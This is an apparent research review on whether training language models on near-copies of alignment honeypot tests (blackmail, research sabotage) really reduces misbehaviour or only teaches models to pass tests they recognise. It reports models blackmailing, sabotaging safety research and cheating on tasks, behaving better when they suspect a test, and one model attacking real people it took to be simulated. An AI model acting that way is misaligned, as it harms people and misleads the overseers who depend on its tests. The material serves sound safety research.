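Haiku 4.5 also trained on near-copies, yet it did best of Anthropic's earlier models in the automated audit the company ran for Opus 4.5, which used about 1,800 conversations per model. Sonnet 4.5 had scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 in an earlier version of the audit. A model trained on near-copies can therefore still behave better in general if other parts of its training improve its behavior. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence because the researchers started from the same model each time and changed only the extra data.

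### What a pass means after such training

Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow faults. If a model is vulnerable to one jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safety training), they consider it sensible to train directly on that jailbreak. A test of a narrow fault covers most of the situations in which the fault occurs, so training the model to pass the test removes most of the fault. They regard blackmail as a symptom of a wider problem, so training on a test for it may remove only the symptom.

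This also makes the test less useful for measurement. The three tests cover a tiny part of what an agent might do, and they are informative only if a model's behavior in them predicts its behavior elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of test scenarios and in 10% of other high-stakes situations. Training on near-copies of the tests might lower the first rate to 0% and leave the second at 10%, while broader training might also lower the second to 2%. Both models would pass, but the first would be five times as likely to misbehave outside the tests. With 52,000 prompts, Anthropic could measure Sonnet 4.5's behavior in these scenarios very precisely, but running more of them would not show how it behaves in different ones.

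A model that still misbehaves after training on near-copies of a test, as Sonnet 4 did 15% of the time, certainly still has the fault, but passing no longer shows that the fault is gone. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

A developer can also make a test less informative without training on it, by using it to choose between datasets. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and compared them by their scores on the three tests. Picking the best of many versions favors those that suit these particular tests, including some that do well by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 19% against 1%, but it could easily explain one of a percentage point or two. The automated assessment is a useful check, although the researchers consulted it as well.

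Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses the problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it, and argues that the risk is not significant for that model. Other evidence can compensate for a test that has become unreliable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits that look for failures.

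### Whether the training teaches models to recognize tests

Near-copies could do a different kind of damage if they taught a model to recognize tests and behave well only in them. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined an early version of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic published the findings. The model commented, unprompted, on being in a test in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But it did no better than the older models when the institute asked them to classify situations as tests or real use, so it was apparently just more inclined to think about tests.

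To see whether this affected the model's behavior, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity related to testing, fiction or fakery, then suppressed them one at a time while the model responded. The table shows how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved with and without this suppression.

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, patterns suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies similar to its training data | about 11% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern |
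| Research sabotage | over 40% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Framing someone for a crime | – | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing random patterns in the near-copies never caused misbehavior, so the effect there is not just the result of disturbing the model. In the worst case, suppressing the patterns linked to recognizing tests removed most of Sonnet 4.5's advantage over Sonnet 4 on scenarios like those in its training, but very little of it on research sabotage. Recognizing a test therefore seems to explain part of the improvement, and more of it where the test resembles the training data. Anthropic cautions that some of these patterns may also carry information about ethics, in which case suppressing them would affect behavior directly.

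These results do not show that the near-copies caused the talk of testing. Anthropic suspected a connection with the parts of its safety training that resemble the tests. For Opus 4.5, it removed the data it suspected, including all the near-copies, and added nothing to discourage talk of testing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5.

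But the rate rose again during the rest of the training, and Anthropic found that the finished Opus 4.5 raised the possibility about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Near-copies therefore cannot be the only cause, since Opus 4.5 never trained on any. Anthropic now suspects training that was meant to help the model think about why a user might have written a prompt. Such training may lead the model to conclude that a prompt was written to test it.

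There is also no sign that training on near-copies makes a model better at telling tests from real use. Souly and colleagues asked models which of two transcripts came from a test and which from the institute's own coding work, and also asked them after a session whether it had been a test. The early version of Opus 4.5 was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 in some of these comparisons, although it had not trained on near-copies and mentioned testing about half as often. How often a model mentions testing is evidently a poor measure of how well it can recognize a test.

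Both models identified the sabotage scenarios fairly well, mainly because the stakes were higher than in everyday coding. When the researchers used the same simulated setting for ordinary coding tasks, no model did much better than chance, and the best reached 62%. More realistic details can therefore disguise a test of everyday work, but a test of blackmail will always involve an unusual situation. Anthropic no longer relies on the three honeypot tests as its main evidence about this risk, because they lead models to speculate so much about being tested.

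More recent work suggests that a model's belief about a test's purpose matters more than its suspicion that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how agents respond to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the test's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and naming a wrong purpose shifted it in the other. If this holds for honeypots, near-copies could distort a test even without making a model more suspicious, because they reveal which behavior is being tested.

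*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that fits this account. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, a task that it could complete by cheating. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the other honeypots, but it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. It also does not show which part of the training was responsible.

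A model that expects tests can pass tests that it would otherwise fail, but it can also do harm in real situations that it mistakes for tests. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated.

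### Broader scenarios

An alternative to near-copies is training data that covers many more situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for this without experiments, using the example of a network that learns to recognize forks. After training on forks with three and five tines, it may recognize one with four if it has learned very well what makes something a fork. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from a new angle, is much further from the training data. A model trained as a chatbot would have to generalize about as far to behave well when running the world.

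The essay recommends adding more kinds of decision, such as whether to help a user who argues that the model must escape its developer's control to prevent a disaster. It also recommends varying details that should make no difference, such as the setting and the length of the conversation. It warns that the method could backfire if the new examples contradict the rest of the training, because a model that reasons well might notice the conflict and resolve it the wrong way.

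A developer who follows the first recommendation and trains on the most dangerous decisions can no longer use similar scenarios as an independent test. The developer would therefore have to keep some kinds of decision out of the training data entirely.

Kutasov and colleagues tested something close to the second recommendation. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. The researchers took training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the request, added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. Scores on the honeypot tests then improved slightly but significantly faster during reinforcement learning.

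This experiment comes closest to the problem of shortcuts. If safe behavior occurs only in plain chats during training, a model can learn to associate the two, and the unused tools weaken that association. The gain was much smaller than that from SpuriVerse's 124 image shortcuts, but these conversations varied only in setting, not in the kind of harm.

### Documents about a model's principles

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about AIs that turn against people. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

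They therefore trained models on text that resembles pretraining data. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well, none of which were designed around the honeypot tests. After training on a large collection of this material, followed by ordinary chat data, a model blackmailed in 19% of cases instead of 65%. Blackmail decreased as the collection grew, up to 350 million tokens, and in a smaller model the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

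The remaining 19% is far above the 1% reached with the advice chats, but those chats were used to correct a finished model, while the documents were given to a pretrained model with no safety training beyond what was in the ordinary chat data. The comparison model was trained without the documents and without an equal amount of unrelated text in their place, so some of the improvement could come from extra training in general. That seems unlikely to explain most of it, since unrelated text has no obvious bearing on blackmail.

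In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly how documents can change what a model learns from examples. They first trained one copy of a small language model on documents that explained certain tastes in cheese by a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that explained the same tastes by a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on identical statements of those tastes, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese statements fit both explanations, and the documents determined which one each copy learned. Many ordinary training examples similarly fit both a shortcut and the intended feature.

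The same method worked on tests like the blackmail one. The researchers wrote principles about self-preservation, trained two open models on documents about those principles, and then fine-tuned the models on short conversations. Misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively. With enough of those conversations, however, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero without the documents. The documents were also closer to the tests than the ones about Claude's constitution, because the principles dealt with the motives that the tests are designed to provoke.

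Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared ways of writing the principles. Adding explanations to a short list of rules reduced misbehavior, but so did adding more detailed rules. Explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fell from 20% with the short list to 12% with the added rules and 2% with explanations.

These experiments extend the result to another developer's models, but they are not an independent replication, because they come from Anthropic's fellowship program and three of the people involved also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues call for replication at other laboratories and warn that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training that they have not documented.
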